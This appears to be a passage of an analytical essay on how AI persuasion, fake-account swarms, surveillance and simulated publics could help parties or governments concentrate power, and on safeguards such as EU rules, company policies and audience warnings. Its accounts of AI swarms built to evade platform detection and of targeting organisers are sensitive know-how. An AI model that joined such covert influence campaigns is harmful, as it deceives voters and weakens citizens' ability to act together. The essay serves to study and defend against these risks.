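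Persuasion only cancels out if somebody argues for the other side. Somebody usually will on a question as prominent as the retirement age. But when the question is what fees pension funds may charge, a few firms have a lot to gain, while millions of savers each stand to lose a little and may never hear about the issue. Cheaper tools would let a volunteer make the savers' case, but someone would still have to decide to do it. The firms might therefore benefit more from AI persuasion on such a question than either party would in an election.

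Even if the two parties' AI persuasion cancelled out, both might have to spend more to end up where they started, and a party that refused to use AI would be at a disadvantage. This could make every party more dependent on the companies that supply the chatbots.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that those companies could gain power even if every campaign had equal access, because they can decide which positions their models will argue for. If the best chatbot argued for the pension reform but refused to argue against it, the opposition would be at a disadvantage whatever its budget.

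### How long a lead in AI lasts

A campaign that can't use the best commercial model can turn to one with open weights, which anyone can download and run. The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best of these had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January. Its earlier estimate was three months. The gap on Epoch AI's index of general ability was about as large as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

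Other measures suggest a longer delay. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months in hacking and related skills as of October 2026. The UK's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on the public ones but eight to ten months on the private ones, whose data developers can't see. Public tests may therefore make open models look better than they are.

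None of these figures measures persuasion, where the lag could be shorter. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, training methods and instructions affected persuasiveness more than model size did, and a campaign can write its own instructions and copy some of the training methods. There may also be a limit to how much a better model can achieve in a conversation, because it won't make voters read faster or pay attention for longer. Strategic planning and hacking have no such obvious limit, so a lead in those could be more valuable.

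But estimates of how far open-weight models lag usually compare them with released models, and companies have newer ones they haven't released. OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024 and still hadn't released it when Forethought's report appeared four months later. If open models trail released ones by four months, and a company's own staff have a model four months before release, insiders are eight months ahead of anyone relying on open weights.

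An eight-month lead could decide an election campaign or a round of coalition talks, since either can begin and end in that time. By the next election, four or five years later, rivals would have something better than the model used to beat them. To stay ahead, the winner would need a new lead each time or a way to make the first victory permanent.

Forethought thinks leads in AI could grow. When Forethought wrote, the cost of training a leading model was rising about 2.5-fold a year, which would leave fewer companies able to compete. It also cites Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI can do all AI research, software improvements alone would produce three years of progress in the first four months. In that case, a four-month lead would be like having ChatGPT when everyone else has GPT-2, a much cruder model from 2019. This forecast depends heavily on how far research can speed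 up without more computer chips.

The report also gives reasons to expect the opposite, though it finds them weaker. The computing power needed to reach a given level of ability was falling by about two-thirds a year. If the computing to train a persuasive model costs $900 million this year, training an equally persuasive one should cost about $300 million next year and $100 million the year after. The number of groups training models close to the best had also risen, and thieves might steal and spread the best ones.

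Both trends can continue together, with fewer organisations able to build the best model and many more able to build one that would have been the best two years earlier. A party that only needs a chatbot good enough to make its case will benefit from the second trend, but a party that needs to outwit an opponent with the newest model may not.

The evidence so far suggests that the ability to persuade with AI will spread widely rather than stay with a few companies. Open models have stayed within a year of the best released models on all these measures. This could change if companies stopped releasing their best systems or if AI began to improve itself much faster.

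### Advantages that rivals can't copy

The owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. Opponents can download a model, but they still have to persuade the assistant's users to switch. The eight-week field experiment by Velez and colleagues suggests that the owner would have to push a view openly to have much effect, and users who objected could leave. This gives some protection in a country with several popular assistants under different owners, but much less if there is only one, or if all the owners want the same favour from the government.

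Governments have personal data that their rivals can't get, including tax, health and benefit records. These records would probably do little to make a chatbot more persuasive, because personal information added very little in the largest experiments, but they would be more useful for putting pressure on people. Forethought notes that governments often lack the staff to use all their legal powers. With cheap AI labour, a government could examine every opposition donor's tax return and prosecute each small mistake, while ignoring the same mistakes by its friends. An opposition party with an equally good model couldn't retaliate, because it has neither the records nor the power to prosecute.

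Being in office has other advantages that don't depend on AI, such as choosing when to announce good news and, in some countries, when to hold the election. But governments also have to defend their record, and voters often grow tired of them. If a pension reform leaves people poorer, a chatbot will struggle to persuade them that it didn't. Challengers can therefore win with worse tools than the government's, as long as they can reach voters and the election is fair.

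### From an advantage to lasting control

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that concentrated power doesn't by itself show that people have permanently lost control. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain why the available means of correction would fail. For AI persuasion, that means explaining why the losers couldn't win the next election, challenge the government in court or break up an overly powerful company.

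Cheaper persuasion would most plausibly concentrate power by helping a party win one election and then change the rules. In Hungary's 2010 election, Fidesz won about 53% of the vote and just over two-thirds of the seats in parliament, which let it adopt a new constitution without the opposition's support. It had only five seats more than a two-thirds majority required. Fidesz did this without AI, but the case shows how a small advantage in votes can produce a large advantage in power. If AI persuasion had won the last few seats needed for that majority, it would have mattered even if the voters it persuaded had changed their minds a month later.

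How easily a persuasive advantage could concentrate power depends on a country's constitution. An advantage of one or two points could be enough where a simple majority in one chamber can replace judges and redraw electoral districts, but is less likely to be enough where changing the basic rules requires two-thirds of both chambers or a referendum. A party a few seats short of the threshold could also use what it knows about individual legislators to find those who would trade their votes for the smallest concessions.

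In a democracy where rivals can still compete, cheaper persuasion by itself seems more likely to destabilize majorities than to make one permanent. The risk of concentrated power is greater where the opposition has already lost. Davidson told AXRP that AI could help the rulers of autocracies such as China and Russia tighten their control, because they already have much of the power they would need and could spread AI loyal to them through the rest of society. Opponents could do little to stop these rulers through persuasion, because the rulers can censor them.

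## How the public's ability to act together could be weakened

A ruler who censors the opposition and can't lose an election can still fall if enough people strike, march or refuse orders. But people may stay at home even when most of them want the ruler gone. Someone who protests alone risks arrest and achieves little, so people tend to join only when they expect enough others to join too.

### Why shared discontent may not lead to action

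The sociologist Mark Granovetter turned this idea into a simple model in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before that person does. Once that many have acted, the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have started.

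Suppose 100 people oppose a pension reform, and each will protest once a certain number of others are protesting. These thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 starts, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are protesting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still start, but nobody would join, because everyone else would be waiting for at least two others.

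| Group of 100 people | Average threshold | Number who protest |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds from 0 to 99 | 49.5 | 100 |
| The person with threshold 1 now has threshold 2 | 49.51 | 1 |
| The 50 most reluctant people have their thresholds doubled | 86.75 | 50 |

An outsider would probably conclude that the first group was furious and the second was content, although the two are almost identical. A government that wanted to prevent the protest would gain more by discouraging one early joiner than by making half the group twice as reluctant. It could discourage that person without changing anyone's opinion of the reform.

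Real crowds are probably less fragile than this. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that a small amount of randomness in people's behaviour makes the outcome less sensitive to such changes. In the second group, any one person who joined on impulse would restart the chain, because two people would then be protesting. If each of the 99 people at home had a 1% chance of joining on impulse, the chance that at least one would is about 63%. A government would therefore have to intervene repeatedly and at many points, which is easier if software can do it.

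People also pretend to support governments they dislike, which the economist Timur Kuran calls preference falsification. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) points out that this can mislead rulers about how much discontent there is. It also misleads citizens, because they can't tell whether their neighbors would join a protest.

Telling people the truth in private may not be enough for them to act together. Suppose everyone in a town gets a letter saying that 80% of the town opposes a reform. Each reader knows this, but doesn't know whether the neighbours read the letter or believed it. For the town to have common knowledge, everyone must know the fact, know that the others know it, and so on. The political scientist Michael Chwe has argued that ceremonies and rallies matter partly because they create common knowledge. Everyone in a full square can see the crowd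 and see that the others see it too.

Chinese protesters managed something similar in November 2022 by holding up blank sheets of paper. Censors had no words to ban, but onlookers understood the message and could assume that others did too.

### Fake crowds

People judge how many others would join partly from what they see online, and fake accounts can distort that impression. Suppose 1,000 people post about a pension reform, 700 against it and 300 for it. If the government adds 800 fake supporters, the share of accounts opposing the reform falls from 70% to 39%. Someone who still opposes the reform but would march only as part of a majority would then stay at home.

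In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (*Science*, 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues warn that AI could make such deception much more effective. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have lasting identities and memories, pursue shared goals while varying what they write, adapt to people's reactions, need little human supervision and can work across platforms. Older networks of fake accounts tended to post similar things at similar times, which helped platforms catch them. Each member of a swarm could have its own slang, habits and history, which could make the swarm harder to catch.

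So far, there is more evidence of attempts than of effects. AI-made fake videos and images appeared in the 2024 campaigns in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States, and the GoLaxy documents describe messages that played down opposition to Hong Kong's security law. Human workers ran the Russian operation on Twitter in 2016, but 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues say the harms from swarms depend on how platforms, the media and politicians respond. Studies of opinions and turnout could also miss the effect that matters most here, a change in what people expect others to do.

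A campaign can target those expectations directly. In the interview *Stephanie Williams, former Special Adviser to the United Nations Secretary-General for Libya* (Costa, 2025), Williams recalls General Haftar's attack on Tripoli in April 2019. An accompanying information campaign made the attack look like a fait accompli, though Haftar's forces met significant resistance.

Fake accounts can also scare off the people who would act first. When Williams led political talks among Libyans in 2020, 17 of the delegates were women. Fake Facebook pages appeared almost at once to shame them and intimidate their families. Facebook removed the pages within 24 hours of the UN reporting them, but one woman still withdrew, and Williams did not ask her why. Swarms could make such harassment cheaper to run and harder to distinguish from real public anger, though nobody seems to have measured how many people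 it would silence.

Some of the damage done by a crowd of fake accounts remains after it is exposed. Once people know that many accounts are fake, a government can dismiss real opponents as bots, and a thousand angry posts no longer show that a thousand people are angry. People can still show their numbers by gathering in public, so the loss would be greatest in countries where the police break up gatherings.

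How much a ruler gains from manipulation also depends on how many sources of information people have. *Information Manipulation, Coordination, and Regime Change* (Edmond, 2013) models a regime that falls only if enough citizens join an uprising. Citizens don't know how strong the regime is, and its propaganda exaggerates its strength. They know it has a reason to lie but can't fully separate the lies from the facts.

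If the number of sources stays the same, the regime becomes harder to overthrow once each source is precise enough. People rely more on a source that is usually precise, so a ruler can gain more by distorting it. If the number of sources grows and manipulating them takes more resources, the regime becomes easier to overthrow, unless economies of scale are so strong that controlling many sources takes few more resources than controlling a few.

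AI could create that exception, because someone who has built a swarm for one platform could presumably use it on another for little extra money. A chatbot that most of a country trusted would be an even easier target, since a government would have to distort only one system. Both ideas are conjecture. Edmond published the model long before such systems existed, and nobody has measured the costs that determine whether these ideas are right.

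### Different messages for different groups

People may also fail to act together because they can't see one another. Suppose that, among the original 100 people, those with even thresholds see only each other, and so do those with odd thresholds. The person with threshold 0 starts protesting, but the next person in the even group won't join until two others have. Nobody in the odd group starts, because each of them needs to see at least one other person protesting first. Only one person protests, even though everyone's threshold is the same as before.

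In a real country, the division might be between older and younger workers. A party's chatbot could tell older workers that the reform protects them from young people who don't want to pay, and tell younger workers that it protects them from pensioners who want too much. Each group might then see the other as an opponent when it could have been an ally. Separate offers to legislators also depend on people not comparing what they have heard.

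Even honest messages can have this effect if people receive them privately. Viewers of a televised speech know that millions of others heard it, but people who discuss the reform with a chatbot don't know what it told anyone else. A million such conversations could therefore leave the country better informed but no more able to coordinate.

Parties have sent different messages to different groups for decades, and AI makes this cheaper. Experiments on tailored messages found that they were, at best, slightly more persuasive, but this gives little reassurance because messages can keep groups apart just by being different. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that swarms could build separate versions of reality for separate communities and make agreement between them less likely, though this is still a projection. A government might want this outcome because an evenly divided public is easier to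 steer, but it might not be able to achieve it.

The main obstacle to dividing groups by having a chatbot tell them different things is that people talk to each other. If an older worker and her son compare what the chatbot told them, they may publish both conversations, and the deception could unite the groups it was meant to divide. This protection is weaker when the messages differ only in emphasis, because nobody can point to a lie.

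### Finding and stopping organisers

The best evidence that rulers worry about people acting together comes from China. King, Pan and Roberts (2013), in *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism But Silences Collective Expression*, collected millions of social media posts from nearly 1,400 services before censors could remove them, then checked which ones disappeared. Posts about events that might bring people onto the streets were much more likely to disappear than other posts, while posts that criticised the state, even harshly, were not.

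Chinese censors removed about 80% of posts about events with potential for collective action, compared with about 10% of posts on other subjects, according to a summary by Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship. The rate was about the same for posts that supported the state as for posts that criticised it, which suggests that the censors were trying to stop people from learning that a crowd was forming, rather than to hide criticism. For example, Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that posts about the artist Ai Weiwei surged after his arrest in April 2011, and that censorship rose sharply.

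Other researchers dispute how far this explains Chinese censorship. *Dilemma of Criticism* describes a rival view, in which the Communist Party mainly bans news that threatens its legitimacy. *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China* (Gueorguiev and Malesky, 2019) re-examines the finding in light of public consultations, in which the government asks for comments and so has a reason to leave criticism online. The dispute is mostly about whether censors also target criticism, and it does little to weaken the evidence that they target collective action.

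Those censors relied heavily on human workers. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied a later tool, the facial recognition systems that Chinese police buy. It used data on 9,267 incidents of unrest and almost 3 million government contracts, according to TerraDaily. A one-standard-deviation rise in local unrest led police to buy about 0.2 standard deviations more AI in the next quarter.

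It is harder to tell whether the purchases reduced unrest, because police buy more AI where they expect trouble. Beraja and colleagues addressed this by looking at weather that makes unrest more likely, since officials can't control it. Where police had one standard deviation more AI, such weather had about a quarter less effect on unrest. Where they had both AI and high-resolution cameras, it had about half as much effect. Cameras alone made no clear difference, and neither did AI bought by other government departments.

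This is the strongest evidence that AI has already made collective action harder, although in the simplest version of the analysis, the one-quarter reduction could plausibly be anything from almost nothing to about a half. Beraja and colleagues also don't think China's stability rests mainly on AI. They also found that police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, which fits the argument that AI could let rulers depend on fewer people. Companies that won these contracts became about three times as likely to start exporting, so other governments may get the technology too.

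Police use facial recognition to identify people they already want to find. Tech Policy Press' *Researchers detail how AI systems can enable authoritarianism* reports that police in Moscow used Sfera, the metro's facial recognition system, to identify people who had joined earlier protests. In 2022, local officials in the Chinese province of Henan reportedly stopped bank customers from travelling to a protest by turning the health codes on their phones red. The officials already knew which customers had lost access to their savings, so they did not need to predict who might protest.

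Predicting who will organise the next protest is much harder. Anastasopoulos and Lian give the example of a system that is 99% accurate and scans a million people, ten of whom are real threats. It would catch most of the ten but also flag about 10,000 innocent people. The police could ignore the list, or chase everyone on it and make thousands of new enemies. People also learn to avoid whatever the system looks for, and local officials distort the data to please their superiors.

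Anastasopoulos and Lian conclude that no amount of computing power can fix this, which seems too strong. In a population of one million, a system that wrongly flagged one innocent person in 10,000 would produce about 100 false alarms, and the police could check those by hand. False alarms also do a government less harm when its response is mild. Arresting 10,000 people would cause outrage, but if a platform showed their posts to fewer readers, most of the 10,000 would never know. However, digital twins have done poorly at predicting individual opinions, so there is little reason to think that today's models could pick out the person who would be second to join a protest.

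Surveillance has also failed to stop very large protests. Iran installed AI cameras to catch women who broke its dress code, but millions still protested across all 31 provinces in January 2026. The regime still needed men who were willing to shoot, and Anastasopoulos and Lian write that it survived through extreme violence that may have killed more than 30,000 people.

### Simulated publics in place of real ones

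Governments can also weaken the public by ceasing to ask people what they think. Jennifer Stromer-Galley, who studies political campaigns at Syracuse University, told Tech Policy Press that leaders who learn about the public from AI may present the public with an artificial picture of itself.

At a public meeting about a pension reform, the government learns what people think, and the people attending learn what the others think. Opponents of the reform can exchange phone numbers and find out that they are a majority. A published poll also lets people see how many others agree with them. If the governing party questions simulated voters instead, it may learn nearly as much, but its opponents learn nothing about each other.

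Relying on simulations could also hurt the government. In the same programme, Claudio Novelli said that language models imitate average behaviour well but reproduce outliers poorly, and outliers often change other people's minds. In Granovetter's example, the outliers include the people with thresholds of 0 and 1. A simulation that left them out would not predict the protest. A dictatorship would also have the problem that its data came from people who were hiding their views.

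Parties already test messages on simulated voters, but nobody seems to have documented a government that has replaced real consultation with simulated consultation. *Peace in the Digital Age*, from the Catalan peace institute ICIP, warns that using AI to represent groups without human participants erodes listening and deliberation. *Habermolt* (2026) proposes instead that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. This could give a voice to people who have no time for meetings. But people would no longer meet, so it would help them act together only if they saw what the representatives had agreed and who supported it.

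### Helping people find common ground

Many researchers think AI could make collective action easier, and some of their evidence is as good as the evidence that AI could make it harder. People often fail to act together because they don't know how much they agree. AI can read thousands of opinions, find the points of agreement and show them to everyone.

The best-tested system is the Habermas Machine, which researchers at Google DeepMind and elsewhere named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system combines those predicted rankings as if they were votes. The members rank the leading statements and criticise the winner, and the system uses their criticisms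 to write a new version. A round takes about 15 minutes.

The second model is a counterpart model of each participant. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* reports that the simulated election did more than any other part of the system to produce statements that groups liked. Models that predicted the most persuasive reply made chatbots only slightly more persuasive. One possible reason is that the same argument often persuades very different people, whereas finding a good compromise depends on knowing how they differ.

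Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Using AI can help groups find common ground on polarizing topics*. That is a modest lead, since 50% would mean no preference. More importantly, groups became less divided after mediated discussions but not after unmediated ones. Tessler and colleagues found the same pattern in a virtual citizens' assembly that matched the makeup of the UK population.

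AI tools that help a group agree could also weaken its ability to act. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an objection by Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it. Other critics say that such tools take the politics out of political questions. Opponents of the pension reform might settle on a mild statement that everyone can accept and drop the demand that would have brought people out to protest.

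Remesh, a commercial platform, works with larger groups. Participants answer a question in their own words and vote on a sample of other people's answers. Software estimates how they would have voted on the rest. Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, used it with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders between April and July 2024, during the war in Gaza. They ranked statements partly by this measure:

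a_min(s) = the smallest value of a(s, G) across all groups G

Here a(s, G) is the share of group G that agrees with statement s. A statement that 95% of one side and 40% of the other agree with scores 40%, so it ranks below one that 70% and 68% agree with, which scores 68%. This keeps the larger side from outvoting the smaller one. A language model rewrote the top-ranked statements more clearly, human experts reviewed them, and the participants held a final vote. At least 84% of each side supported every statement in the final set, which included joint demands to world leaders.

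This shows that the method can work during a war, but not that it would work with the general public. The participants had already chosen to work for peace, there was no comparison group, and Konya works for Remesh. Konya and colleagues call the project a case study, not research.

The United Nations has used Remesh more widely. *Practical Guidance for Digital Inclusion* (2026), by the Finnish peace mediation organisation CMI, lists more than 20 settings, including Afghanistan and Yemen, with up to 1,000 people taking part at once. In Libya, Williams held five live online dialogues over five months, mainly with young people. The vast majority of participants wanted elections, although people on social media were claiming that only the Muslim Brotherhood did. The dialogues trended online, and they are close to a direct test of whether AI can help create common knowledge. ICIP says they put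 pressure on Libya's politicians, but the national elections planned for December 2021 didn't take place.

### Cheaper organising and independent advice

AI could also reduce the work of organising. A volunteer group can use it to translate leaflets, answer members' questions and find a meeting time. It could also use a chatbot to get its supporters to act, as in the British petition experiments. CMI used WhatsApp chatbots to collect the views of young Yemenis, who could reply by voice in their own dialects.

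Supporters of this view can argue that AI should help the weaker side more, because cheap labour matters most to groups that had little help before. Governments already had propagandists, analysts and police, while a group of tenants or pensioners had a few volunteers.

This argument has force, but there are two reasons to doubt that the benefits will cancel out the harms. First, members' time and courage often limit a movement, and AI adds little to either. *Habermolt* points out that AI makes a mediator faster, but participants must still read, write and come back. Second, honest groups can't use every method their opponents can. Schroeder and colleagues argue that groups with good aims can't simply build swarms of their own, because they would have to deceive people, and because outrage and fear spread more easily online than careful arguments.

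Independent advice could help in a different way. A worker whose employer says a strike would be illegal can ask a chatbot whether that is true. Someone in a country with state-run television can get a second account of a protest. In Edmond's terms, each assistant that a government doesn't control is another source it would have to manipulate, and more sources usually make a regime weaker. But the worker gets her advice in private, so she doesn't learn that her colleagues got the same answer, and an honest chatbot might even tell her that hardly anyone has joined the strike yet.

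### Who controls the tools

Whether these tools help the public depends largely on who runs them. China requires companies that offer generative AI to verify users' identities, control content and have people review politically sensitive functions. A chatbot under those rules is a poor source of independent advice on organising a strike, and asking it for that advice could be dangerous.

Elsewhere, companies own most of the tools. Google DeepMind built the Habermas Machine but has published the questions and data from the experiments. Others could build a similar system from ordinary chatbots. Remesh belongs to a private company, and its clients choose the questions. In the Israeli and Palestinian project, representatives of all sides reviewed the questions first, which made it harder for anyone to steer the answers.

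Data from online consultations can also endanger activists. CMI warns that parties to a conflict may monitor the consultations and retaliate, and it recommends anonymous platforms that store as little data as possible. But on an anonymous platform, participants can't be sure who else is taking part, and people who want to wreck the process can join.

Whether a group dialogue helps people act together also depends on who sees the results. Remesh's live dialogues show participants what share of the group agrees with them, so people who thought they were alone can discover that they are in the majority. A government could run the same dialogue and keep those figures to itself, so that only it would know which demands united its opponents.

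## Safeguards at each step

Laws, company policies and public warnings can make it harder for a party to use AI to build lasting power. Some limit what the party can learn about voters, while others restrict its messages, prepare people to resist them or prevent a small group from controlling the best models. Researchers have tested only a few of these safeguards, and a government can use several of them against its opponents.

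### Limits on political profiling

The GDPR, the EU's main data protection law, gives special protection to data about political opinions, health and religion. An organisation generally needs a person's explicit consent, or one of a few legal exceptions, to record or infer their political opinions. Online platforms also can't use profiling based on such data to choose which advertisements to show someone. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) explain that this ban applies even when the GDPR would allow the processing, so a user's consent doesn't lift it.

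The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/900 on the transparency and targeting of political advertising* (2024) requires anyone who uses personal data to target political advertisements online to have collected the data directly from the person and to have their explicit consent for that use. The governing party couldn't buy a list of homeowners over 60 and show them a version of its case for pension reform tailored to them. It could email a newsletter to its subscribers without meeting these requirements, but only if it didn't use their data to decide who got which version.

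Advertisers must also disclose which groups they targeted, what kinds of data they used and whether they used AI. This could expose a party that tells older and younger workers different things, because each group could look up what the other saw. The European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* says the regulation has applied in full since October 2025 and a pilot public database of advertisements opened a year later. Using the database is voluntary for now, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU political ad repository targets transparency after regulation takes effect* (2026).

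These rules don't cover much of the modelling. A party can build simulated voters from census tables and anonymous surveys without using any identifiable person's data. The GDPR also has an exception for information that people have clearly made public themselves, which covers most of what a rival needs to simulate a party leader. Limiting personal data wouldn't make chatbots much less persuasive either, since personal information added only 0.4 points in the largest experiments. Data limits do more to stop a party from working out whom to approach, or a government from searching private records for ways to pressure people.

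The regulation's biggest effect so far is that Google and Meta stopped selling political advertisements in the EU, which its drafters probably didn't want. Meta blamed "unworkable requirements" and legal uncertainty in *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025). The European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) warned that the rules could become largely symbolic if nobody offered the services they regulate.

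But political advertisements continued to appear on the platforms. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) describes a study of Cyprus's parliamentary election in May 2026. Researchers searched the platforms' advertising libraries for the names of parties and 753 candidates. They found at least 2,457 political advertisements on Meta's platforms, where one candidate kept advertising after 19 violations. TikTok, which has banned political advertisements since 2019, had 887, from all 15 registered parties. Google had only 15, all from one advertiser.

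Google checked who was buying advertisements, while Meta asked buyers whether their advertisement was political and didn't check whether they were candidates. The comparison suggests that platforms should verify advertisers instead of trying to judge every advertisement, though it isn't an experiment, and campaigns may have wanted Google's advertisements less. Enforcement also doesn't have to take much work. The study took two people about a month each, and Meta issued 687 takedown notices within 30 hours of meeting them.

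### Rules on manipulation and disclosure

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative uses of AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if they seriously impair people's ability to make an informed decision, lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or are likely to cause significant harm.

A chatbot that openly argued for the pension reform would probably be legal under this test, however persuasive it was. An assistant that covertly argued for it while helping people plan holidays would come closer to breaking the law, but a regulator would struggle to prove that it had broken the law. Velez and colleagues could barely detect the effect of their covert campaign even with a randomised comparison group, which a regulator investigating a real campaign would not have. The regulator would also have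 to show that voting differently counts as significant harm.

The Act also classes AI meant to influence elections as high-risk, which brings duties such as record-keeping and human oversight. This category excludes tools whose output the public never sees directly, so simulated voters used inside a campaign office would probably not be covered. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until December 2027 at the latest.

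Chatbots must also make clear that they are AI unless this is obvious, but disclosure may not make people harder to persuade. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not reliably reduce their influence.

*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) notes that the United States has no federal law on the use of AI in elections. Federal regulators ruled in 2024 that existing limits on automated calls cover AI-generated voices, and many states have laws on AI-made fakes in campaigns. These rules mostly concern impersonation and don't stop a chatbot from making a one-sided argument in its own voice.

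Disclosure would deter deceptive uses of AI better if voters punished the parties responsible. *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke, 2025) tested whether they do in surveys of more than 7,600 Americans. People strongly disliked deceptive uses of AI, but learning that a party had used AI deceptively did not significantly lower either supporters' or opponents' opinion of it. Learning this did make people more likely to favour strict regulation, including a ban on AI development. A party could therefore gain from deception while the whole AI industry faced tighter regulation as a result.

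### What AI companies allow

AI companies can refuse to serve campaigns. OpenAI's usage policies, revised in October 2025, prohibit political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic's, revised in September 2025, allow more political work but prohibit deception and voter targeting.

The models don't reliably refuse requests that break such policies. When Chen, Kalla and Le told models from four leading companies to argue about immigration and the minimum wage, the models did so persuasively. Companies therefore have to detect banned campaigns from how customers use their accounts, and a campaign can avoid detection by running an open model on its own computers. A company could also abuse its policy to win a favour from the government, by closing the opposition's account and ignoring violations by the governing party.

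Companies also decide how chatbots answer voters. Bode and Groome report that only 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. In tests by Kevin Greene of Princeton University, answers about when, where and how to vote were about 92% to 95% accurate, but accuracy was lower in Spanish and some models refused to answer. A refusal limits a company's influence over the result when a voter asks which candidate to choose, but only leaves people less informed when they ask for the date of the election.

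Leading developers also publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. OpenAI's original framework included persuasion, but the company removed it in April 2025, saying it would handle the risk through its usage policies, its rules for how models behave and investigations of misuse. In September 2025, Google DeepMind added a threshold for "harmful manipulation" to its framework. A model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to systematically change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm.

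OpenAI's approach is defensible because persuasiveness depends heavily on what a customer does with a model. For example, picking the best of several replies can make a small model much more persuasive, so a test before release could miss much of what a campaign would later achieve. But policies on use can't stop someone who has stolen the model or who runs the company. A threshold at least commits the company to looking for the problem before release.

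The two approaches may differ less in Europe, because both companies have signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. This risk includes attempts to influence important decision-makers as well as the public, so the requirement could apply to a model that is unusually good at manipulating a coalition partner.

### Warning the audience

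Governments and companies may be able to prepare people for manipulative messages they can't stop. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT tried to change their minds, under instructions not to invent evidence.

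Before the conversation, some people saw a warning that ChatGPT's training data was biased against their party, along with a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, with a politician from the other side. This warning reduced persuasion by 28%, with a margin of error from 16% to 40%. Of the people who saw it, 22% completely abandoned the belief in question, compared with 34% of those who saw no warning. A more general notice that AI can be biased had no detectable effect.

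The warning worked partly by making people write more and push back harder against the chatbot, but there was little sign that they simply dismissed what it said. They also trusted AI chatbots in general slightly less afterward.

In this experiment, though, the chatbot was correcting mistakes, so the warning made people less likely to accept accurate information. The warning was also easy to tailor to either party using true facts. Republicans read that Altman had given money to Democrats, and Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund. If a chatbot corrected a government's pension figures, the government could use the same method to discredit the chatbot.

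A warning about persuasion may damage trust in AI less than one about partisan bias. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) showed people a short paragraph explaining that someone can instruct an AI to persuade them and that it may present information selectively. In two experiments with 3,208 Americans, covering housing policy and 15 other political questions, people who read the warning changed their opinions about 48% less. Telling people which side the AI would take made no clear difference. General trust in AI fell by less than one point on a 100-point scale, a drop that could be due to chance.

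On average, the warnings reduced the change of opinion by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, a smaller effect than the percentage makes it sound. The experiments also had no group that skipped the conversation, so some of the opinion change used for comparison may have had nothing to do with persuasion. The AI always took one side of a debatable question, so Orchinik and Rand didn't test whether their warning would also stop people from accepting a correction.

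Longer lessons might help people tell good persuasion from bad. Fan and colleagues had people play a language model in training, choosing the next word and then the answers that a human judge would prefer. Afterwards, an AI asked them for a charitable donation, tried to get money out of them for no good reason or recommended a hotel. Their odds of being persuaded were 42% lower than those of people who had watched a video about the history of AI. If half of the video group were persuaded, about 37% of those who had played the model would be.

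Among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more to charity and less to the AI that had no good reason to ask. This is encouraging, but the experiment had only 274 participants across all three situations, none of which was political, and the overall result was barely statistically significant.

In all these studies, people encountered the AI soon after the warning or lesson. Nobody knows whether the protection would last for months, or whether people would stop reading a warning they saw every day. A party also has little reason to warn voters about its own chatbot, although a law could require it to.

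Warnings wouldn't change much in an election where both parties persuade equally well, because halving both parties' influence would still leave them equal. They would help more against the owner of a popular assistant whose persuasion nobody else can counter.

### Free speech and who enforces the rules

Rules against manipulation can restrict legitimate argument. Officials who decide whether a chatbot's case against a pension reform is manipulative may find the opposition's arguments more manipulative than the government's. American courts are especially wary of such restrictions. In 2025 a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-made election content because it violated freedom of speech.

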